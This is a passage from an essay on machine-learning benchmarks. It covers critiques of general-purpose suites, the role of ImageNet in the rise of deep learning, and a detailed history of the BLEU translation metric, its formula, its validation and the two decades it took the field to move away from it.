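An obvious response is to keep adding tasks until the suite covers everything. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues compare this to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to display everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms are devoted to arbitrary categories, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

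Raji and colleagues criticize ImageNet and GLUE, whose creators presented them as steps toward general visual recognition and general language understanding. They argue that any real suite is finite, its tasks are specific, and its data comes from a particular place and time. Builders usually choose whatever tasks they can get hold of, without a theory of the ability being tested. DARPA's early tests avoided the problem because nobody claimed that a speech test measured anything but speech recognition.

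A score on 200 letters is informative about other letters because the 200 are a random sample. For eight language tasks to be informative about language understanding in the same way, someone would have to list all the tasks that understanding involves and draw eight at random. Nobody has such a list, so making the suite longer doesn't make it representative. A broad suite could still predict performance on many new tasks if models that do well on some tasks tend to do well on others. Researchers have to check this on tasks outside the suite, and it may hold for one generation of models and fail for the next. Raji and colleagues object mainly to the claim of generality, and don't deny that such benchmarks are useful.

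Claims that a suite is general can narrow a field, because people who believe it covers language have little reason to work on what it leaves out. Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues (2026) give an example from the social sciences in *BenCSSmark*. Standard suites include hate speech, but a political scientist may need to separate hateful messages to politicians from merely critical ones. Social scientists label such data by hand every year, but it rarely reaches the suites that developers use to test their models. *BenCSSmark* collects 27 of these datasets, all in French.

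### Who owns the test

Several papers from 2026 make the complaint about power. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that whoever defines a successful benchmark gains control over what other people work on, what counts as success and who profits from it. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that a practice can be oppressive even when everyone involved behaves defensibly. Scores also reach journalists and regulators who can't easily check them and tend to treat them as knowledge about what AI can do.

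One of their cases is FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for it, and the two kept this quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a high FrontierMath score, in December 2024. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. This is good evidence of a conflict of interest, but little evidence that OpenAI steered anyone else's research. Their point about languages is more relevant to steering. Most popular language-model benchmarks test only English, so a company that spends money on data in a less common language doesn't raise its leaderboard score by doing so.

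Few rival benchmarks become standards, although anyone is free to publish one, as Branford and Kraft acknowledge. The organizations in charge have also changed. Koch and Peterson describe companies gradually taking over as sponsors, and quote Kenneth Church, by then a former research director at the Chinese company Baidu, saying that "NIST no longer matters". DARPA and NIST did not enter their own competitions, but some of the institutions that supply benchmarks today also compete on them.

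Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, are more concerned with lost ideas. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and turns out to be useful for another. Engineers designed graphics chips to draw pictures on screens, and the chips later made deep learning practical. An idea can only be reused like this if someone keeps working on it while it looks uncompetitive, and benchmarks make that harder. Lotfi and colleagues call the resulting loss an "exaptation tax". Another 2026 paper, *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, goes further and proposes that the field stop treating a small leaderboard gain as its main unit of value.

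At least one of Lotfi and colleagues' examples does not support their case. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which learn to make realistic images by trying to fool a second network, explicitly made no claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it. Reviewers could evidently still recognise an idea that came without a record score, at least in 2014.

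### Did deep learning win on merit?

The simplest counterargument is that researchers moved to deep learning because it worked. That explanation is hard to separate from selection by benchmark, but a few kinds of evidence would help.

If deep learning had spread mainly because benchmarks favoured it, it should have spread more slowly in fields that don't compete on them. *From inference to prediction* (2026) compares how different sciences use machine learning. Since 2015, the number of papers using deep learning and AI has grown faster than scientific output as a whole in all four broad domains it covers. These include the social sciences, which according to Chatelain and colleagues have never relied on benchmarks to build up knowledge. This is some evidence that deep learning spread on its merits. But logistic regression, an old statistical method that shows how each factor changes the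 odds of an outcome, remains well established in medicine, which suggests that what a field accepts as good evidence affects which methods survive there. Neither finding is decisive, since scientists may have copied a fashion from computer science, and the older method may simply suit medical questions.

Fields can also narrow without any benchmark. Neural networks fell out of favour after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that the simple networks of the time could not solve certain basic problems. Networks lost ground again around 2000, though accounts of the reasons differ. Lotfi and colleagues say that support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the day. Koch and Peterson add that networks were hard to train and that support vector machines had attractive theory behind them. If Koch and Peterson are right, the broader standards that critics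 want back helped push aside the method that later won. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar point in 2017, when two researchers compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why it worked. He said that sticking to methods because they have a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light.

The most direct test would give the losing methods the same resources as the winning ones. Musgrave and colleagues were able to do this for loss functions by retraining them all under equal conditions. Doing it for a whole family of methods would take a decade of tuning by thousands of people, and probably computer chips designed for the purpose. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the progress that was lost. They compare this to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will matter. That is a reasonable argument for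 spending something on unfashionable methods, but it doesn't establish how much to spend.

Koch and Peterson object that accuracy was the only thing that counted, so a method got no credit for needing less data or electricity, or for being something people could understand. The overwhelming evidence that deep learning is more accurate addresses only part of that complaint.

### ImageNet, the case both sides claim

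ImageNet's yearly competition began in 2010 and used about 1.3 million labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. According to Koch and Peterson, its design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, which LeCun built in 1989. The main novelty was that AlexNet's creators trained it on graphics cards, which let them use 60 million parameters instead of LeNet's roughly 10,000.

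Supporters of benchmarks see the rise of deep learning as their best case. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a lot of stigma around deep learning, and thinks people changed their minds only because of a striking result on a benchmark everyone understood. Without such a result, he says, acceptance might have taken many more years, or might still not have come. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay accepts much of the ethical and political case against benchmarks but still calls ImageNet "inseparable from the deep learning revolution".

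Critics can reply that the ImageNet contest favored the winning method. ImageNet had roughly 100 times as many images as the popular datasets before it, and Koch and Peterson note that other families of methods could not exploit large datasets or graphics cards to the same extent. The gap might have been much smaller on a few thousand photographs, but researchers treated the result as a judgment on the methods in general.

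Koch and Peterson concede that neural networks were making similar gains on other image datasets and in language, which suggests that the shift would have come without ImageNet, though later. For *ImageNot* (2024), Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt built a dataset of similar size with very different images and labels, and trained the best-known ImageNet designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, so the ranking did not depend on ImageNet's particular photographs. But all of these designs were deep networks, and accuracy was again the measure, so the experiment doesn't show how other families would have done or what a different measure would have favoured.

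The two sides mostly describe different periods. Up to 2012, the shared test let an unpopular method beat the established ones in public. The same thing had happened in DARPA's first speech contest in 1987, when a statistical system that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering" narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules, then won decisively the following year. After 2012, the test mostly rewarded people for improving the method that had become the new favourite.

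Unlike the two challengers, which were ready to win when they entered, neural machine translation needed years to catch up. Lotfi and colleagues point out that researchers had proposed neural approaches by 1997, but these became competitive only around 2014, once the data, hardware and training methods had improved enough. Until then, a leaderboard gave researchers no reason to work on them.

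## How BLEU works and why translation research adopted it

Translation researchers could track the slow rise of neural systems because they had a cheap way to score them. Four IBM researchers introduced that score, BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy"), in a 2002 paper. Before then, researchers had to pay people to read the output to find out whether one system translated better than another.

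### Evaluation by human readers

DARPA, which was called ARPA from 1993 to 1996, began planning regular tests of its translation projects in 1991. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that the 1992 round used a panel of professional translators, who graded each output as if a human translator had written it. The organisers gave up on the panel because few experts in a given language pair could spare a week or more, and those who came struggled to agree.

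They turned to ordinary English speakers who knew no foreign language. To judge *adequacy*, a reader compared the machine's output with a professional translation, fragment by fragment, and rated how much of the information the output preserved. To judge *fluency*, the same reader rated each sentence as English without looking at the professional translation. The evaluation also included a multiple-choice comprehension test.

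In January 1994, 30 readers spent a day judging translations from French, Spanish and Japanese. They made 23,060 judgments, an average of 769 each. Their ratings depended on the reader, the text, and even the order of the texts in the booklet. For the next round, in August, the organisers collected 5,360 judgments for each system, five times as many as in January.

Human ratings of one version of a translation program did not apply to the next. If a team had its program rated in August and changed it in September, it had to wait for the next round of ratings to learn whether the change had helped. "BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" (Papineni et al., 2002) says that developers need to evaluate quality constantly.

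### Counting shared word sequences

BLEU measures what share of the n-grams (sequences of $n$ consecutive words) in a machine's translation also occur in one or more human *reference translations*. It does this separately for single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four. Papineni thought that matching single words would indicate adequacy and matching longer sequences would indicate fluency.

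A plain count would be easy to cheat. Suppose the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and a program outputs the word "the" seven times. Every one of its words occurs in the reference, so it would get 7 out of 7. BLEU therefore *clips* the count. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the program gets credit for two and scores 2/7. With several references, the limit is the highest number of times the n-gram occurs in any one of them. For a whole test set, the clipped precision for length $n$ is

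$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{s}\sum_{g}\min\big(\text{count}_s(g),\ \text{ref}_s(g)\big)}{\sum_{s}\sum_{g}\text{count}_s(g)}$$

where $s$ runs over the translated sentences and $g$ over the different n-grams in each, $\text{count}_s(g)$ is how often $g$ occurs in the machine's sentence, and $\text{ref}_s(g)$ is the limit set by the references.

Precision has another loophole, because a program can leave out whatever it is unsure of. The output "on the mat" has perfect precision for single words, pairs and triples. BLEU deals with this through a *brevity penalty*,

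$$BP=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the total length of the machine's output and $r$ the total length of the references, taking for each sentence the reference closest in length. "On the mat" has three words against six, so the penalty multiplies its score by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

The full score is the penalty times the geometric mean of the four precisions:

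$$\text{BLEU}=BP\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big)=BP\cdot\sqrt[4]{p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4}$$

The IBM team chose a geometric mean because precision drops steeply as word sequences get longer. In an ordinary average, the scores for single words would far outweigh the scores for longer sequences.

### Two wrong translations of one sentence

Here are two faulty translations scored against the reference "the cat is on the mat".

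| | "the cat sat on the mat" | "the cat is not on the mat" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 5/6 | 6/7 |
| Pairs | 3/5 | 4/6 |
| Triples | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| **Score up to triples** | **0.50** | **0.61** |
| Sequences of four | 0/3 | 0/4 |
| **Full BLEU** | **0** | **0** |

Neither translation is shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty does not apply. With sequences of up to three words, the first translation's score is the cube root of $\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac14$, which is exactly 0.50. The second translation scores higher although it reverses the meaning, because BLEU counts the extra "not" like any other surplus word, and it spoils only the sequences that run across it. Rico Sennrich, a pioneer of neural translation, warns in Slator's *How BLEU Measures Translation and Why It Matters* that BLEU may take off very little for a small change that completely alters a sentence's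 meaning.

The full score is zero for both translations, because neither shares a sequence of four words with the reference and a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. Researchers who need scores for single sentences usually *smooth* them, for instance by adding a small amount to each count.

The IBM team meant BLEU for whole test sets, and expected that to solve both problems. The zeros do go away, because BLEU adds up the matches from all the sentences before dividing. Suppose the test set has one more sentence, ten words long, which the program translates correctly except for the fourth word. That sentence alone has precisions of 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7. Pooled with "the cat sat on the mat", the precisions become 14/16, 10/14, 6/12 and 3/10, and the full score is 0.55. In a test set of 500 sentences, at least a few four-word sequences will almost always match.

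Averaging is less certain to correct for the misplaced "not". The team argued that BLEU misjudges single sentences in both directions and that the errors cancel out over a large test set, which they summed up as "quantity leads to quality". That works if the errors affect all systems about equally. If two programs both drop a "not" once in every hundred sentences, BLEU's insensitivity to the error can't change their order. If one program drops it ten times as often, BLEU may rank the two wrongly, and a larger test set would make that ranking more precise without correcting it.

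### The original validation

In *Bleu*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) tested whether the metric's scores matched human opinion. They scored five English versions of about 500 sentences from 40 Chinese news stories. Three versions came from commercial programs and two from human translators. Two groups of ten people then rated all five versions of 50 of the sentences from 1 to 5. One group were native English speakers who judged only readability. The other were native Chinese speakers who had lived in the United States for several years and could compare each translation with the original. None of the judges was a professional translator.

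The correlation between BLEU and the average rating was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. These figures are less impressive than they look because each rests on only five data points, three programs and two people. The people had BLEU scores of about 0.19 and 0.26, while the best program scored 0.09. Almost any sensible measure would put the people well above the programs, and that gap alone would produce a high correlation. BLEU also ranked the three programs in the same order as the judges did, but a random ranking would do that one time in six.

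The team offered BLEU as an understudy for skilled human judges "when there is need for quick or frequent evaluations". They hoped it would help researchers find good ideas faster, but didn't propose to do without human judges altogether. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002), by three of the four team members (Papineni, Roukos and Todd Ward) and two researchers from the US non-profit MITRE, compared BLEU with human judgments on translations from Arabic, French and Spanish as well as Chinese.

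### DARPA and NIST adopt the score

BLEU was in official use before the BLEU paper came out. IBM presented the idea in July 2001 at a Philadelphia meeting of TIDES, DARPA's new language programme. *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Doddington, 2002) reports that DARPA was impressed by how well BLEU's scores correlated with human judgments and commissioned NIST to build a scoring tool. By the following year, the tool provided the main measure for translation research in TIDES.

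NIST first ran its own validation, using the old human ratings from 1994 and new ones for Chinese. Doddington reports correlations above 90 per cent for machine translations on every comparison except the fluency of translations from Japanese, where the programs were all about equally good. The correlation was much lower for professional human translators. Both exceptions suggest that the score worked best when translations clearly differed in quality. The Chinese ratings also covered only six commercial programs. Nine research systems had taken part, but nobody had judged their output, even though TIDES was going to use the score on research systems.

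The human ratings were also imperfect. NIST's *Automatic Evaluation of Language Translation using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics* (2001) reports that, for the French translations of 1994, an early version of NIST's score agreed 93.5 per cent with adequacy ratings and 97.8 per cent with fluency ratings. The two kinds of rating agreed only 90.9 per cent with each other. The score also varied less from document to document than the readers' ratings did, relative to the differences between systems. A consistent score can still be consistently wrong, but consistency was valuable to DARPA, which wanted to detect progress from one year to the next.

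NIST also changed the formula to give more weight to rare word sequences, partly to keep anyone from raising a score with common phrases, and replaced the geometric mean with an arithmetic one. In Doddington's tests, this version tracked adequacy better than BLEU in all four collections of translations, but tracked fluency better only for Chinese. It didn't become the standard, and NIST (2006) used IBM's BLEU as the automatic measure in that year's evaluation results.

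A group could use the score at almost no cost with NIST's free program and a set of reference translations. Doddington found that a second reference did not significantly improve the correlation with human judgment. NIST (2002) charged no entry fee for its 2002 evaluation and sent out about 100 news stories each in Chinese and Arabic on 10 June. Teams had four days to return their translations by e-mail. They usually got a score back within minutes, but had to wait for a workshop in late July to see the human judgments. Afterwards they could keep the reference translations for further research. In a footnote to the evaluation plan, NIST said that later evaluations might use only automatic scoring if it proved adequate.

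### Training systems on the score itself

In 2003 the German computer scientist Franz Josef Och found a way to make BLEU part of how a system was built. The statistical systems of the time chose among possible translations by adding up several partial scores:

$$\hat e=\arg\max_{e}\ \sum_{m}\lambda_m\,h_m(e,f)$$

Here $f$ is the foreign sentence, $e$ a possible English translation, and each $h_m$ a partial score. One score might measure how natural the English is, another might measure how often its phrases translate the foreign ones in the training data, and a third might count its words. The weights $\lambda_m$ determine how much each score matters. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (2003), Och searched for the weights that gave the best evaluation score on a set of sentences with known translations.

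The search is awkward because a small change in a weight usually leaves every chosen translation as it was. BLEU then stays the same too, so there is no slope to climb. Och (2005), in *Statistical Machine Translation*, a tutorial given after a move to Google, explains the way round this:

1. Translate the sentences with the current weights, and keep the best 1,000 to 10,000 candidates for each.
2. Vary one weight and hold the others fixed. Each candidate's total is then a straight line, and the winner changes only where two lines cross.
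3. Compute BLEU between the crossing points, and note the best value for that weight.
4. Do the same for every weight, make the change that helps most, and repeat until nothing improves. Start again from several random points, in case the search got stuck.
5. Translate again with the new weights, add the new candidates to the old ones, and go back to step 2. This usually settles down after 7 to 20 rounds.

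The two cat sentences show what can happen in step 2. Suppose that, before counting words, "the cat sat on the mat" has a total of −4.0 and "the cat is not on the mat" has −4.6. If $w$ is the weight on the number of words, the totals become $-4.0+6w$ and $-4.6+7w$, which are equal at $w=0.6$. The second sentence has the higher BLEU score when matches are counted up to triples, so a search on this example alone would set $w$ above 0.6 and pick the translation with the wrong meaning. A real search uses hundreds of sentences and only a few weights, which is why Och thought overfitting was manageable.

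Och also tuned the same system separately to each of four measures and scored every version on all four. Two of the measures are word error rates, for which lower is better, and one of these ignores word order.

| Tuned to | Word error rate | Word error rate, ignoring order | BLEU (%) | NIST score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | **70** | 53 | 15 | 5.9 |
| Word error rate, ignoring order | 72 | **52** | 17 | 6.6 |
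| BLEU | 77 | 55 | **20** | 6.9 |
| NIST score | 74 | 53 | 19 | **7.1** |

Each version did best on the measure Och had tuned it to. A team that tuned to word error rate would score five BLEU points lower than one that tuned to BLEU, so once BLEU decided the rankings, teams had a strong reason to tune to it. The table doesn't show which version readers would have preferred. Och concluded that better metrics could lead directly to better translation, but the same reasoning implies that tuning to a metric can also reproduce its faults in the system.

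By 2005 Och described this kind of tuning as standard in the best systems at NIST's evaluation. The alternative was a lot of adjustment by hand. Neubig and Watanabe later surveyed 12 years of work on such methods and called tuning a fundamental part of "virtually all modern systems". Tuning also made BLEU harder to replace, because a new metric had to be fast enough to run thousands of times during the process.

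### What the field gained

The most obvious gain was that researchers could run more experiments. In the 2005 tutorial, Och reports training the part of an Arabic translation system that scores how natural the English is on ten different amounts of text, from 75 million words to a collection that included 219 billion words from the web. Each doubling of the news text added about half a BLEU point, while doubling the translated text added about 2.5 points. At the August 1994 rate, people would have had to make more than 50,000 judgments to compare ten versions by hand.

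Because BLEU scores were available the same day, researchers could also test ideas that would probably fail and that nobody would have hired readers to judge. Och found that four bits were enough to store each probability in the language model, where programs commonly used 32 or 64. Another test shortened English words to their first four or five letters while the system matched words between the two languages. The BLEU score rose slightly, though not significantly.

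Results from different groups became comparable as well, at least within NIST's evaluations. In 2005, 21 groups from the United States, Europe and China translated the same news stories. The best research system for Arabic scored 51 per cent, and some commercial programs scored between 10 and 34. Part of that gap may come from the research teams having tuned to BLEU, but a newcomer could at least see which approach was ahead. Och calls the yearly evaluations highly important for recent progress. (Google's system had done well in them.)

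Comparisons outside those evaluations were much less reliable. Och warned that scores from different test sets or different numbers of references weren't comparable, and that on a test of 20,000 words a difference of less than about one point could be chance. Och called "believing in very small BLEU score differences" a frequent mistake. NIST also cautioned in the 2005 results that BLEU could not distinguish subtle differences between high-quality translations. Och had already seen programs beat the estimated BLEU score of human translators on some test sets, even though the programs' translations were still worse to read. Och said the field might need a new metric if machine translation kept improving.

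## Why known flaws in BLEU took so long to change practice

Researchers reported serious faults in BLEU soon after its introduction and kept reporting them for two decades. A standard's faults matter less if the field corrects them quickly, so it's important to know how long correction takes. BLEU is a good test case because both its faults and its use are unusually well documented.

### The first counterexamples

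*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) dates the first warning to 2003, when Deborah Coughlin compared BLEU with human judgments on a large scale and found one case where they disagreed. She also had preliminary evidence that BLEU favoured statistical systems over other kinds.

Callison-Burch and colleagues first showed how BLEU could fail in principle, because it checks word order only within short sequences. In the earlier example, "the cat sat on the mat" shares the pieces "the cat" and "on the mat" with its reference. Those two pieces and the leftover "sat" can go in any of six orders, including "sat on the mat the cat", without changing the score. In general, a sentence of $k$ words with $b$ pairs of adjacent words that match the reference has at least $(k-b)!$ such orders. One real machine translation had ten matching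 pairs among its 18 words and punctuation marks, so it had at least $8!$, or 40,320, such orders.

In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. For one sentence, a reference translation had an Iranian named Kharazi saying he "would boycott the conference". The judges' favourite had "will not attend", which is right but doesn't match the reference's words. The entry that BLEU ranked second left out the boycott, but it shared 27 single words with the references, against 24 for the favourite, and roughly as many longer word sequences. Two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for meaning, and gave the favourite 5 and 4.

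Across seven entries, BLEU accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in the adequacy ratings. Without the raters' favourite entry, the figure rose to 87 per cent. That entry wasn't fully automatic, because English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. The other six were statistical systems of the same type, and most had weights tuned to BLEU. BLEU may therefore have worked well for comparing similar systems but badly for comparing different ones.

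To test this, Callison-Burch and colleagues took Systran, a commercial program built on hand-written rules, and trained two statistical systems on debates from the European Parliament. They gave one system all the training data and the other only a 64th of it, which left it with a BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system. The judges rated Systran far higher than one would expect from its BLEU score. The test was small, and its sentences came from the same debates as the training data, which probably helped the statistical systems match the wording of the reference translations.

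Callison-Burch and colleagues still approved of BLEU for tracking changes to one system, comparing similar systems, and tuning weights until something better came along. They advised against using it to compare very different approaches. They also suggested revisiting ideas that researchers had dropped because they did not raise BLEU scores, such as using grammar or working out which sense of a word is meant.

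### Scores that were not comparable

Twelve years later, Post (2018) described a simpler problem in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*. Two papers could report BLEU scores on the same test set and the scores still might not be comparable. A scoring program has to split text into words before it can count matches, and papers did this differently. For example, "rich-text" can be one word or three. Papers also differed on whether words had to match in capitalization.

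Post scored the output of one system from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation that runs the field's main shared tasks, after preparing the text in three different ways. The score varied by 0.5 to 1.8 points, depending on the language pair. From German to English, the same translations scored 31.2, 31.7 or 33.0. Many papers claimed improvements smaller than that. Post also checked seven influential papers and couldn't tell which settings four of them had used, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. A popular English–German test set also had two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and many researchers didn't know this.

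Post's remedy was a free program called SacreBLEU. It downloads the test set, splits the text into words itself, and prints a line recording every setting. Post was not trying to replace BLEU and called it, on the whole, "a boon to the community."

### How well BLEU agreed with people

The best case for BLEU comes from a critic, Reiter, whose *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter compared BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as the amount of virus in AIDS patients' blood, which is used to judge a drug instead of survival time. Following criteria from a German health institute, Reiter counted correlations of 0.85 or more as high and those from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium.

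BLEU's correlations with human judgments were mostly medium or high for whole translation systems, but poor for single texts and for programs that write text rather than translate it. Reiter concluded that developers could use BLEU to weed out bad ideas, its original purpose, but that a paper shouldn't rely mainly on BLEU as evidence that a method works.

One reason was that the correlation varied so much from year to year, even for news translation between the same two languages at WMT:

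| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| English to German | 0.26 | 0.58 | −0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

In 2009, BLEU tended to rank English–German systems higher when people ranked them lower. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) suggests that strong rule-based systems caused many of the low correlations before 2013. If so, Callison-Burch and colleagues had already found the cause in 2006, and the correlation later improved partly because those systems dropped out of the competition. WMT changed its correlation formula in 2014, so figures from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

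Mathur and colleagues also showed that high correlations could be misleading. If people rate four systems 70, 71, 72 and 73, and BLEU gives them 30, 28, 31 and 29, the correlation is zero. Adding a terrible fifth system, which people rate 40 and BLEU scores at 10, raises the correlation to 0.99, although BLEU is still useless for choosing among the first four.

To find such outliers, Mathur and colleagues computed for each system's human score $s_i$

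$$z_i=\frac{s_i-\text{median}(s)}{1.483\times\text{median}\,|s-\text{median}(s)|}$$

and removed systems with a $z$ above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example, the fifth system has a $z$ of about −21 and none of the others goes beyond 1.4. On the 2019 WMT results from English to German, removing two of 22 systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. A metric called ESIM, which uses a neural network, fell only from 0.99 to 0.93. From English to Kazakh, BLEU dropped from 0.85 to 0.58. The effect can also go the other way. From Gujarati to English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 because the metric had overrated the outlier.

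Researchers usually want to know which of two systems is better, so Mathur and colleagues also compared systems in pairs. When BLEU showed a statistically significant difference of less than three points, human judges found no significant difference more than half the time. Even when the gap was three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Most papers reported gains of one or two points. Mathur and colleagues called for retiring BLEU but warned that no automatic metric was an adequate substitute for human judges.

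### The calls to stop using BLEU

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) used much more data. Between 2018 and 2021, Microsoft had paid bilingual raters to score translations from 4,380 systems, covering 101 languages and 2.3 million sentences. Kocmi and colleagues counted how often each metric gave the higher score to the same system as the raters did.

| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | The 1,717 pairs with a significant human preference |
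|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% |

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings, and chrF is a simple metric that matches sequences of characters instead of words. BLEU scored the worse system higher in 203 of the system pairs where human raters had a significant preference. In half of those, the gap was at least 1.3 BLEU points, and many researchers trusted gaps of one or two points.

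Kocmi and colleagues also asked whether BLEU had led Microsoft to reject good systems. Developers there usually sent a new model to human raters only if its BLEU score had gone up. When the researchers compared Microsoft's systems with other companies', BLEU agreed with the raters on 90.7 per cent of pairs and COMET on 98.4. On pairs of successive Microsoft models, BLEU had the highest agreement, at 99.4 per cent, probably because models with a lower BLEU score rarely reached the raters, which left few pairs where the raters could disagree with BLEU. The researchers infer that Microsoft threw away some models people would have preferred, but they call this indirect evidence. Nobody rated the rejected models, so the number of good ones could be large or close to zero.

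*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi et al., 2021) advised researchers, "Do not use BLEU". The 2022 paper on WMT's yearly metrics competition, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag et al., 2022), had a similar instruction in its subtitle, which began "Stop Using BLEU". It ranked 20 metrics by their agreement with professional translators and trained raters, who had marked and weighted individual errors. Across 201 comparisons, BLEU came 19th, and last among the metrics that use a reference translation. For the first time since 2008, nobody entered a new metric based purely on matching words or characters.

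Some of the organisers worked for Unbabel, which develops COMET, and a new version of COMET came second. The organisers report that its developers used none of the test data. More seriously, the result depended on the raters. When crowd workers compared each translation with a reference, a variant of BLEU came first, BLEU itself fourth, and the winner of the main ranking eleventh. Freitag and colleagues blame the crowd workers, 63 per cent of whose ratings had already failed quality checks, and suspect that they compared the wording without paying attention to the meaning. That is plausible, but NIST's early validation of BLEU had also used readers who compared machine output with a professional translation, so some of BLEU's good reputation may have come from judges who, like BLEU, were matching wording.

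### What researchers did in the meantime

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, checked how researchers had responded to these warnings. They read 769 papers from the leading computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020 that each compared at least two translation systems. They recorded which metrics each paper used, whether people had judged the translations, whether the authors had tested for statistical significance, and whether they had copied scores from earlier papers.

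BLEU appeared in 98.8 per cent of the papers, and 74.3 per cent relied on it alone, with no other metric and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 that share was 82.1 per cent, so practice had been getting worse as the warnings accumulated. Kocmi (2022) used the same data in a lecture, *MT Evaluation*, and put the share of papers with any human evaluation below 10 per cent. Significance testing peaked at 65 per cent of papers in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016.

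Copying scores from earlier papers was rare before 2015, but nearly 40 per cent of papers did it in 2019 and 2020. Many of them compared systems trained or tested on different data, so readers couldn't tell whether a gain came from the new method. In those two years, 38 papers (17.4 per cent) relied on BLEU alone, copied scores without using SacreBLEU, skipped significance tests and compared systems built on different data.

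Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics and claimed that each was better than BLEU. Outside the papers that introduced them, 89 per cent never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences. Only two, chrF and RIBES, appeared in more than two papers.

Marie and colleagues also gave an example from WMT's 2020 Japanese-to-English contest, where one system scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than another, but the second did better on chrF and with the human judges. When they replaced one sentence in the second system's output with a single word repeated 10,000 times, its BLEU score fell from 25.5 to 18.7, a drop most readers would consider enormous. A significance test correctly found no reliable difference between the two versions, since only one sentence had changed.

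Other researchers noticed this criticism. Marie and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL, one of the conferences whose papers they had criticised.

*Order in the Evaluation Court* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger and more recent count. It used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers published between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appeared in 87.4 per cent of the translation papers, and COMET had also become a major metric. About 26 per cent of the translation papers included human evaluation. That share is higher than the one Marie and colleagues found, but they counted only evaluations of overall quality, so the two figures may not be comparable. The BLEU figure is also approximate. When people checked 110 papers, they agreed with the models about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper had used automatic metrics at all.

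*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) calls COMET the most widely used trained metric. It also warns that the problem Post described may have returned, because a COMET score can depend on the model and software versions a researcher uses.

| Year | Years since BLEU's publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 | Coughlin reports a case where BLEU and people disagree |
| 2006 | 4 | Callison-Burch and colleagues show that BLEU underrates a rule-based system |
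| 2018 | 16 | Post releases SacreBLEU, and Reiter advises against relying mainly on BLEU in papers |
| 2019–2020 | 17–18 | 82 per cent of papers still use BLEU alone |
| 2020–2022 | 18–20 | Three studies call for an end to BLEU as the standard |
| 2024 | 22 | COMET is in wide use, mostly alongside BLEU |

A better metric became common only 15 to 18 years after the 2006 paper, and BLEU is still in use.

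### Explanations for the delay

Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers kept using BLEU to compare their results with older ones. But these comparisons were often worthless. Marie and colleagues raised one system's score from 25.5 to 27.8 just by processing its output and the references differently. The need for comparison doesn't explain why so many papers reported only BLEU, either. From 2018, SacreBLEU could also compute chrF, so adding a second score took almost no effort. Kocmi and colleagues propose that authors publish their systems' translations, which would let anyone score old systems with a new metric.

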